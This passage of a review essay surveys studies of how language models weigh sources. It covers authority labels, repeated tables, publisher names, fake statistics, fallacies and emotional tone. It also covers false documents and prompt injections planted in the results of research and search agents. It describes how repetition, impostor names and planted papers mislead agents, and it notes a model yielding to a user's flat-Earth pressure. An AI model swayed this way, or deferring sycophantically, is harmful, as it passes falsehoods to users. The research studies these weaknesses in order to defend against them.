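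The physician's endorsement shifted the model's answers substantially, whether it was right or wrong. A wrong endorsement from the physician also concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer options, so the model was more confident in its errors. In the first row, a student's endorsement of the right option made the model less accurate, apparently because the model moved away from whatever the student suggested. This would make sense only if first-year students did worse than chance.

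Results for other models were less orderly. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 52% on the same exam without a hint, 70% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option, and 46% when a physician did. A wrong hint should not make a model better at medicine, so the extra line may have helped in some unrelated way, perhaps by clarifying the expected answer format. Comparing ranks with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the no-hint score, and the 24-point drop from student to physician still shows an effect of rank.

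Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. But they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters instead of letting the model write a response, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason before answering.

### When two sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models respond when two sources contradict each other on a subject the models know nothing about, as can happen with search results. They invented people, buildings and companies, and made pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They asked 13 open models for the disputed detail, first with no sources and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The models' training could not favour either version, so the change in each answer's probability measured the source's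 influence.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with any type of source than to one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both kinds of institution (government agencies and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (named people and social media accounts). Government agencies came first in the combined ranking and newspapers second. Within each type, all the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. This is reasonable, because a doctorate doesn't make someone much more likely to know a stranger's date of birth.

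Most of the models seldom declined to answer, even when they had the option "Can't be answered" and the tables gave no way to settle the question. OLMo-2 7B gave that option a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability when no sources were shown, 59%, but adding sources lowered this to 46%.

Repetition could overturn the whole ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a majority of social media accounts, and presented the accounts in three ways:

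| How the social media claim appears | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6 |

The models shifted five times as far when one account repeated itself as when two accounts shared a table, even though a second account might add new evidence and a repeat can't. In the first two arrangements, all 13 models came to favour social media over the government. Their preference for institutional sources therefore gives little protection against anyone who can get the same text into the search results twice.

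Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, so that its answer probabilities when a table appeared twice matched those of the untrained version when the table appeared once. They combined this training with a prompt to consider the sources. When a government table was compared with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5. When a government table was compared with one from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2. Training had used only newspapers and named people as sources, so the reduction carried over to new types of source.

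The method preserves the model's existing ranking, so it can't correct a bad one. Real repetition is also less uniform than repeating an identical table, because websites paraphrase each other.

### Choosing what the user sees

Agents also decide which articles, products and papers to show people, and a familiar name can influence that choice even when no one makes a false claim. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same content but named different outlets as the source, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models in particular consistently favoured some outlets, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

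To test this on real articles, the researchers used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. When they swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices largely followed the names. Articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under a centrist or left-leaning name. A good part of what earlier researchers had interpreted as a preference for left-leaning content was a preference for certain publishers.

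These preferences can be sensible. Across the models, the *New England Journal of Medicine* was chosen in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. But recognition also depends on how a name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by using a name that resembles a respected one.

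Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, followed this up with agents that run their own searches for products, hotels and academic papers. A judge model, which could not see the sources, checked how many of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, with position on the page held constant, to find which sites each of 12 models favoured. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

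They then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent chose just one of the two, it picked the worse result 19% of the time if both sites were neutral, 68% if the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and 2% if those sites were reversed. These are medians across models and subjects. Some difference was inevitable, since a favoured site is defined as one the agent picks more often, but a difference this large means that a site's name could easily outweigh a stated requirement. In every subject, every model also picked the same items more often when they were relabelled with a favoured source.

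In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers for a research question. They kept each paper's title and abstract but changed its signs of status (the authors' details, venue and citation count). Swapping these details between high-status and low-status papers changed the recommendation in 39% of cases. Giving mid-ranking papers inflated credentials changed it in 22%, and changes tended to favour the higher-status paper.

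Chance accounts for some of this, because the models ran at default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different recommendations. On the other hand, the averages include runs in which the prompt told the model to disregard prestige. In a pilot on three small models, venue mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indices, which combine how many papers they have published with how often those papers are cited. Citations to the paper itself mattered less, and the authors' institutions hardly mattered.

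### Was it a mistake to believe the "verified" source?

The models' behavior in nearly all these experiments was arguably reasonable. A "verified" label usually means that somebody has checked something, and Kumar and Chopra's prompts gave the models no reason to doubt it. A person who got the same note from a colleague might well change their answer too.

Grok was right on 91% of the questions without help. By the Bayesian standard, when there are two possible answers, it should switch on a typical question if it expects the source to be right more than 91% of the time. The note includes no accuracy figure, but 95% is a plausible guess for a verified source. If that is right, many of Grok's switches were reasonable and led to wrong answers only because the researchers had made the note wrong. Switching is much harder to defend on questions where a model should be nearly certain.

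Kumar and Chopra also do not report how the models answered with accurate notes, which they used to study the models' internal activity.

Mammen and colleagues report results for both right and wrong endorsements, and their figures partly support the defence. A physician's endorsement raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 38 points when it was right and lowered it by 36 when it was wrong. If physicians' errors don't cluster on particular questions, deferring to them this much would improve the model's overall accuracy as long as they were right more than about 48% of the time. Physicians surely do better than that on medical exams. The drop under wrong endorsements is a risk if someone can pose as a physician, but it isn't by itself evidence of poor judgement.

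Paying attention to authority can also help models answer correctly from real web pages. For *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten pages from a search engine. Five models answered from all ten pages, and then from only the pages whose web addresses they had rated most authoritative. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when it kept a single page, and all five models improved by at least 5 percentage points however many pages they kept. Choosing pages by relevance instead usually lowered accuracy.

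The researchers deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites on subjects prone to misinformation, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary searches. The models also judged real web addresses, which are better grounds for trust than the word "verified" in a page's own text.

Other experiments are better evidence against the defence because they change something that should make no difference. The clearest example is repetition in *Whose Facts Win?*, since posting the same table twice doesn't make a source more reliable. Schuster and colleagues' ranking of sources is weaker evidence because both versions of each fact were fictional. Preferring the civil registry to a social media account was therefore never an error, and it is probably good policy.

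In another example, Khan and colleagues removed the names of news outlets and gave models only credentials, such as an outlet's age. Models often treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as different levels of prestige, even when both phrases gave the same age. A reader could reasonably give age a lot of weight or none, but the phrasing should not change that weight. A model's choices are also hard to defend as reasonable when the test states a source's accuracy, as *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* does.

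In Song and colleagues' study, picking a hotel that misses one of the user's requirements looks like a mistake, but an agent might reasonably expect a better-known site to be stronger on things that the user didn't mention and the search result didn't show. Supplying missing information weakened the preference for favoured sites, which suggests that the agents were partly using the name in place of facts. Jinadu and colleagues' swaps are also hard to interpret, because a good venue is some evidence of a sound paper. A change of recommendation therefore isn't necessarily irrational, even if a user who asked for the paper that best addresses a question would want the choice to be based on the abstract.

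The most direct test is to pair both true and false claims with both good and bad sources. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) did this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, using a second benchmark also called AuthorityBench. They gave seven models true and false claims in law, medicine, science and general knowledge, with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. A judge model marked each reply as a hallucination or not.

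Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims by 3 to 22 points in every model. On false claims, they raised the rate by up to 5 points in both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, but lowered it by 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. If a hallucination means rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one, fabricated citations made the last three models less likely to accept claims, whether true or false, which would be a rise in c and the opposite of deference.

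That reading is uncertain because the judge's label doesn't record whether a model accepted the claim. A model might get the label for saying something false about the citation, even if it got the claim right. Half of the citations also came from a different field than the claim, and a law journal cited for a medical fact should arouse suspicion. The journal's prestige made almost no difference, although venue was the strongest influence on the paper recommendations. The tasks may explain this, since the recommender needed some way to choose among ten papers, while Khurana and colleagues' models had one claim that they could check against what they had learned in training.

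## Does the wording of a source matter, apart from who wrote it?

To measure the effect of wording, researchers keep a text's author fixed or hidden and change how the text reads.

In an early experiment of this kind, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages that supported each answer. They took the most relevant passage from each page, without the page's web address or date. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to answer using only those two. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

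The researchers then edited the "yes" passages to see which changes raised the win rate. Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references or contact details for an invented author, or by making the text more confident, technical or objective. Others made the passage more obviously relevant, for example by repeating keywords or adding an opening line to say the text was about the question. A control edit added only "Thanks for reading!"

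The style edits generally did no better than the control, and some did worse. The relevance edits helped substantially, even the opening line, which gives no evidence for either answer. The pattern was similar in the unedited passages, where readability was unrelated to win rate but similarity to the question strongly predicted it in every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored features people use to judge a website, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

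Some of the edits changed more than the style. Another model, Claude Instant, did most of the rewriting. In one published example, the original passage says that a desk phone is "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advises readers to use one to check strange requests. The "objective" version says that landlines may be more secure and drops the advice. If models found that version less convincing, the weaker claim could be the reason. One of the relevance edits had the opposite problem, since it added a sentence that stated the answer outright.

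In *GEO*, short for "generative engine optimization", Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested ways for website owners to make their pages more prominent in AI search, including adding statistics, adding quotations and using an authoritative tone. They measured how much of a page's text appeared in the answer. As Wan and colleagues point out, this doesn't measure whether the page changes the answer. A model could quote a page at length in an answer that contradicts it.

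### Four sources and six versions of one message

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to office work. In one version, an investment team discusses a company in a message thread and wants to know its customer retention, the share of customers who stay. Four sources give different figures: a senior partner, a bank's research report, the team's own analyst and an executive at one of the company's customers. The partner then asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In the other two versions, a marketing team estimates the return on its advertising, and a county health department estimates how many residents have a disease.

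The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways. These are the versions for a retention figure of 75%:

| Version | What the analyst says about the 75% figure |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | It comes from "my churn model" |
| Suitable method | The model used 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several groups of customers |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
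| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable method | The model used a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" and other technical steps that don't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, plus a measure of how well the model fits its data |

The researchers also varied which sources agreed with one another, whether anyone disclosed a conflict of interest, and whether the thread hinted at the partner's seniority. This produced 2,304 combinations in each subject. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of about 138,000 runs per model across all subjects.

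A reader can check the retention statistics without any outside information. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a sample pins down a figure. For a proportion p measured in a sample of n, it is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, this gives an interval of 73.3% to 76.7%, about 3.5 percentage points wide. The analyst's valid interval is somewhat wider, which is plausible after a correction for multiple comparisons. The impossible interval is 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the analyst would have needed about 58² times as many accounts, or roughly eight million, instead of the 2,400 reported in the same message.

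The other two flaws take more knowledge to spot. The marketing analyst compares advertising across 14 regions. These can be divided into two groups of seven in only 3,432 ways, so the test can't produce a p-value below about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. The health analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between disease levels in wastewater and in clinics. Pradhan and Goley estimate that measurements this noisy allow a correlation of at most about 0.75, and they put the highest published value at about 0.87. This flaw is less clear-cut than the others because the 0.75 limit is an estimate.

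To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers adapted weight of advice, replacing the model's first estimate with the average of the other sources:

index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

An index of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one run, the analyst reported 49% retention with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, while the other three sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight. It estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

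### How much the impossible statistics counted

The table shows results for threads in which the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Rise in index from bare claim to suitable method with valid statistics | Index with valid statistics | Index with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
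| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Most of the rise came from the description of the method. Valid statistics added some more, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. The 74% applies only to the increase from adding statistics. For example, if a method alone gave an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.57.

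Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics deserve no more credit than missing ones, so in this example the index should have stayed at 0.50. One could argue for an even stricter standard, since an analyst who reports an impossible interval is probably careless or dishonest, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the message.

Unsuitable methods, with or without statistics, had little more influence than a bare claim, so the models weren't simply responding to technical vocabulary. OLMo was a partial exception. When the researchers asked which source it would rely on most, it chose the analyst 78% of the time if the analyst's message contained an unsuitable method with statistics, compared with 9% for a bare claim. The other five models chose the analyst 26% to 37% of the time when the message contained an unsuitable method with statistics.

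When the models named the most credible source without giving an estimate, they chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the analyst with a bare claim. This also helps rule out the possibility that a precise number pulled their estimates towards it even though they didn't trust its source.

Presentation mattered far more than rank in this experiment. Valid methods and statistics raised the index by 0.45 on average, while disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by 0.02 and hinting at the partner's seniority by 0.00. But the last two cues were subtle, and an explicit title or warning might have had more effect. The partner's seniority was suggested mainly by a mention of an investment committee meeting, and the partner described the figure only as "my read". One conflict of interest appeared as "They came in on the B", which a reader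 has to recognise as a reference to an earlier funding round.

### Flaws that models could find and flaws they missed

Models might accept an impossible statistic because they can't recognise that it's impossible, or because they don't check. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers gave each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

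The models identified the impossible confidence interval in 95% to 100% of reviews, and the unsuitable methods in at least 76% when the message included statistics. Five of them identified the excessive correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. The models rarely identified the impossible p-value, with rates from 0% to 23%. These hit rates have no matching false-alarm rates, so a reviewer that called every correlation suspiciously high would score well on the health example.

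The 74% average therefore combines three rather different situations. In marketing, the models mostly couldn't find the flaw even when they were looking for it, so they gave the p-value credit because they lacked the relevant knowledge, not because they failed to use it.

In the retention threads, where every model could find the flaw, several did discount it. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, averaged over all patterns of agreement. These are the shares for retention:

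| Model | Method alone | With valid interval | With impossible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

The first three models gave the impossible interval about as much credit as no interval, as the researchers' standard requires. Opus was even stricter when it had to name the most credible source. It chose the analyst 94% of the time with the method alone, 98% with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one.

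The health threads are the best evidence that models can be swayed by a claim even when they can explain what is wrong with it. Five of the six models could usually explain the flaw in the 0.97 correlation, yet all six gave the analyst a larger share of influence with that figure than with the valid correlation of 0.71. In Opus, the share rose from 75% to 84%. A higher correlation is normally better evidence, so the mistake was taking the 0.97 figure at face value rather than giving more weight to a higher correlation.

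The models' written reasoning shows that they seldom checked the statistics. In the retention threads, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of runs, and they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. In the other two subjects, they questioned the statistic in at most about 6% of runs.

It is still reasonable to prefer an analyst who describes a method, because the description names the data, the period and the sample size, which makes it more than persuasive framing. In the retention thread, the other sources offer a partner's impression, a bank's unexplained figure and a second-hand remark, so many people would also side with the analyst. But the description is easy to fake, since someone who invents a retention rate can also invent 2,400 accounts. Such invention is probably less common among colleagues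 than on the open web.

### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that style barely mattered, but Pradhan and Goley found in 2026 that the presentation of a single message could move an estimate most of the way from one figure to another. These results conflict less than they seem to, because in both experiments technical language had little effect when it didn't bear on the question. Wan and colleagues told Claude to make passages more technical without changing their content. When Pradhan and Goley's message described a suitable method, it added content by explaining how the analyst had arrived at the disputed number. A model that looks mainly for relevant text would respond more to that explanation than to an unrelated reference or a formal tone.

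The competing texts also differed in length and detail. The web passages averaged 365 words, and many contained evidence of their own. In the message threads, most of the analyst's rivals gave a number in a sentence or two, so a message describing a method would have stood out.

The type of answer may also have mattered, because a numerical estimate would show a shift in confidence too small to change a yes-or-no answer. Win rates reflect some of these shifts, since each passage is compared with several others and some comparisons are close.

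Another possibility is that newer models do give more weight to text that looks rigorous than older ones do. The 2024 experiment used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and no model appears in both studies. Running the original edits on current models would help settle this.

In both studies, models' judgement of a text in isolation poorly predicted how they used it. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of individual passages from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to which passages the models favoured over others.

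### Bad arguments for false claims

A source can also give a persuasive-sounding reason that doesn't support its claim. In an early study, *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to talk models out of correct answers over several turns of conversation. For each false claim, their dataset, Farm, contains separate messages appealing to logic, credibility and emotion.

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025), which reused the dataset, found that the logical messages were the most effective. That ranking doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a logical argument for a false claim can include invented facts that would be evidence if true, while an emotional plea may offer none. The messages also came from a conversation partner, so some of the models may have been deferring to a user rather than believing a source.

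The most persuasive strategy may also depend on the claim. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where an appeal to authority persuaded GPT-4o of false claims about real people, while presenting many superficially plausible arguments worked better for general knowledge.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested rhetorical framing on a much larger scale, in a benchmark published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They put false medical claims into hospital discharge notes, social media discussions and short clinical scenarios. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes how they presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a logical fallacy, using a different fallacy each time. HealthExec reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement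 from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

The results by framing were:

| Framing of the false claim | Share of claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 34.6% |
| Slippery slope (a warning that one step will lead to a chain of bad consequences) | 33.9% |
| Appeal to popularity | 11.9% |

The neutral and popularity figures come from ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, and the other two from *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*. Of the ten fallacies, only authority and slippery slope raised acceptance, while the other eight lowered it or made no difference.

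The authority appeal added only three percentage points, even though it cited "a senior clinician with extensive experience" (quoted in heise's *Medical False Statements*). Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" had a much larger effect on most models, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. Omar and colleagues also recorded whether models spotted the fallacies. If the prompts asked the models to look for bad arguments, that could have made them harder to persuade, which would also help to explain why most of the fallacies backfired.

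The popularity result is surprising because, in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, models followed social media accounts over a government agency once the same table appeared twice. According to heise, the popularity appeal said only that many people supported the statement. Models may have learned to distrust claims of wide agreement while still being influenced by repetition.

It isn't clear whether the models that resisted these framings could tell true claims from false ones or just tended to reject claims. The benchmark can't separate sensitivity from response bias because every claim in it was false.

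The format of the document also seemed to matter. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted errors in realistic discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. In one of Mount Sinai's examples, a discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

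The comparison between hospital discharge notes and social media posts is only limited evidence about the effect of wording. The discharge notes were genuine apart from one invented recommendation, while the posts repeated common health myths that models may have seen corrected during training. Hospital notes also deserve more trust than posts by strangers. A better test would put the same claims, some true and some false, into both formats.

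### Emotional wording

There is much less evidence on emotional appeals. Among the framings with published figures here, the slippery-slope warning is the closest to an appeal to fear, and it raised acceptance by about two percentage points. *The Earth is Flat because* included emotional messages, but they came from a conversation partner rather than a source. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 first resisted a user's claim that the Earth is flat, then accepted it once the user made the disagreement a matter of trust between them. This is a single conversation, and the pressure again came from the user, so it is closer to sycophancy than to belief in a source.

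Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, rewrote retrieved passages in emotional and sarcastic tones to test how well models understood them. *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) extended this to 11 emotions and trained a model to translate passages back into neutral language, which improved results by about 3%, partly by helping with sarcasm. Sarcasm carries information, because a model that misses it may take a passage to mean the opposite of what its author meant.

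Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, collected passages written by people in a range of emotional tones and asked unemotional factual questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of questions correctly when the passage was neutral, 36% when it was happy, 34% when it was sad or fearful and 31% when it was angry. Training on the dataset raised all these scores, but the score for angry passages was still 16 points lower than for neutral ones.

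Tone may not account for the whole gap. The angry passages may also have been harder to understand, since the passages were human-written rather than one passage rewritten in several tones. The model was also small by current standards.

Emotion in the user's own message seems to matter less. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before each question and usually found only small changes in accuracy. For instance, an angry sentence lowered Llama 3.3's score on school mathematics problems from 95.0% to 94.6%. Such a sentence contains no claim that could mislead the model, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of emotional wording in sources.

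Reichman and colleagues' experiments measure comprehension, or whether a model can find the right answer in an emotional passage. They don't show whether emotion makes a false passage more believable. An angry tone could affect how well a model understands a page without affecting how much it trusts the page, or the reverse. Even on comprehension, the researchers say little is known about how the tone of retrieved passages affects answers.

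Evidence on belief is even scarcer. To get it, researchers could write the same claim in neutral, frightened and angry language, without changing its facts or source, and place each version in a page that an agent retrieves. Peng, Chen and colleagues' *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* introduces a collection of more than ten million pieces of misinformation that vary in style as well as content, and researchers could draw some of the test material from it. The test would also need true claims in the same styles, such as real safety warnings.

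## What happens when an agent searches, compares and acts over many steps?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a few short texts and asked for an answer straight away. An agent that works over many steps has more chances to avoid a mistake, because it can look for a second source or drop a claim that nothing else supports. But it can also copy a false claim into its notes and later rely on them.

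Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how deep research agents handle false documents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* They took 100 research questions from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of tasks for such agents, and had a model invent one false conclusion for each. One question asks how chemists should simulate an electric field around a catalyst when they don't know which way the catalyst is facing. The false conclusion is that a program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves the problem automatically, improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, and has been accepted by over 92% of research groups in the field.

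The same model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, then wrote documents that supported each false conclusion. They were written in four styles (research paper, news article, blog and social media post) and attributed to publishers of high, medium or low authority. For the catalyst question, the publishers ranged from an invented "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" to a forum for fans of the software. The researchers told the model to write equally well for all three levels, so that only the publisher's name and web address showed its authority. The documents contained no commands to the agent.

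The researchers checked all 100 conclusions against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed research and confirmed that each was false. Five models with web search also examined every document. If any of them judged the central claim to be real, the generating model rewrote the document, and the researchers kept only documents that all five labelled misleading. After they removed some low-quality texts by hand, 5,933 documents remained.

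The agents combined two open-source harnesses, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Zhu and colleagues added the false documents to the material the agents could retrieve, alongside real search results. A judge model then read each final report and counted it as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. The judge agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

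### One false paper among real search results

None of the reports reached the false conclusion without the false documents. When the pool included a single high-authority paper, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations of harness and model. An agent was unlikely to invent the same keyword by chance, so the zero was expected, but it confirms that the documents caused the errors.

Adding more documents had little effect on adoption, which rose to 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. Repetition had a large effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, where the repeated claim competed with another answer to the same question. Many of Zhu and colleagues' inventions probably had no direct rival, so one document may have been enough for agents to accept them.

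The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its web search, so they left it on and supplied the documents as local files. The table shows adoption with up to three false documents.

| False documents | Six open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
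| Blogs, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

For the open-source agents, style made a bigger difference than the publisher's authority. But the styles also differ in how much apparent evidence they include. In the catalyst example, the paper describes tests on 100 systems and gives the error before and after, while the post states only the main claims in one sentence. Pradhan and Goley's models also gave a figure more weight when its author described a method, so the agents may have been responding to the extra detail rather than to the style of a paper.

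Gemini relied much more on the publisher and nearly always disregarded papers from low-authority sources. Because all the planted documents were false, the experiment can't show whether this was good judgement or a bias that would also have led Gemini to disregard a sound paper from an obscure institute. Gemini was also working with supplied files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a page it found on the web.

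An agent can't adopt a claim that it never retrieves, so the adoption rate is a product of two others:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a false document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion

For high-authority papers, Zhu and colleagues report how often each harness retrieved a false document and how often it then adopted the conclusion. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a false document on 94% of tasks and adopted the conclusion on 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. WebThinker retrieved one on 72% and adopted the conclusion on 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. Most of the difference arose because WebThinker retrieved the documents less often. With Qwen3.5, both harnesses retrieved a false document on nearly every task, but WebThinker was more likely to reject the conclusion. Agents may have adopted conclusions from posts less often than from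 papers partly because a short post matches fewer searches.

Believing a paper from a leading institute is often reasonable, and the quality of the writing gave the agents no sign that the documents were misleading. But the agents had a search engine and could have looked for the new keyword in the Gaussian manual. All three models that ran the agents were also among the five that had labelled every document misleading. So a model could reject a document when asked to check it, yet endorse the same document's conclusion when asked to write a report.

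The checkers had a perfect record because the researchers rewrote or discarded any document that got past one of them. Their record also doesn't show how often they would have flagged a true paper. Still, each model had rejected every document that remained, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why the agents accepted so many. Asking the agents to verify claims, or adding a fact-checking step at the end, reduced adoption but did not eliminate it.

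### Whether more searching helps

The effect of false documents depended heavily on when the agent received them. When Zhu and colleagues put the documents in the first list of search results, the agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports. This rose to 44.2% when the documents could appear only in later searches, and to 85.5% when they were added to the end of the last list, just before the agent wrote its report.

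WebThinker adopted early documents much less often than DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%) but late documents slightly more often (87.7% against 83.3%). WebThinker breaks a question into smaller ones, compresses what it finds into notes, and drafts its report section by section, which gives an early claim more chances to drop out. Its high adoption of late documents suggests that it wasn't reading more critically. Whether the documents came first, last or in between in a list of results made little difference, with adoption between 64.5% and 66.2%.

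These results have several possible explanations. Agents may use later searches to check what they found earlier. They may instead gather so much other material that a false claim has little effect, or they may give extra weight to whatever they read last.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly varied how much agents searched. Each of its 300 test cases paired a harmless question with one unreliable website, which a model generated and the researchers added to the end of a list of real search results. The sites contained misinformation, biased material, advertising, harmful content or prompt injections. The cases concerned developments after the models' training had ended, so an agent couldn't rely on memory alone. A judge model decided whether the final answer passed on the intended harm.

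GPT-4.1-mini gave a harmful answer in 90.5% of runs when it received the results of a single search, and in 77.8% when it could call the search tool itself up to three times. In a deep research harness, the rate fell to 57.4%. Most of this reduction seems to come from using more searches. When the researchers made the tool-calling agent use every search it was allowed, its rate was 50% with three searches, 44% with six and 37% with nine. When it could decide when to stop, the rate stayed at about 74% whatever the limit, because it often stopped after too few searches.

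Some of the benefit probably comes from dilution. Harmful answers were also more common when each search returned fewer results, which made the bad site a larger share of what the model read. An agent that finds nine good pages and one bad one can give a good answer without noticing the bad one.

Misinformation was the most damaging of the five types of content, but agents were better at resisting prompt injection. GPT-5 never followed the injected instructions when it ran as a tool-calling agent, but other unreliable content still affected it. This fits Kumar and Chopra's distinction between resisting instructions and judging facts.

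The rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The models they tested date from 2025, and results varied widely between them. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling, gave a harmful answer in 4.6% of runs.

Harmful answers did not look worse to a reader. A second judge model scored how useful each answer seemed, without checking the facts, and gave tool-calling agents an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable site and 91.4 without it.

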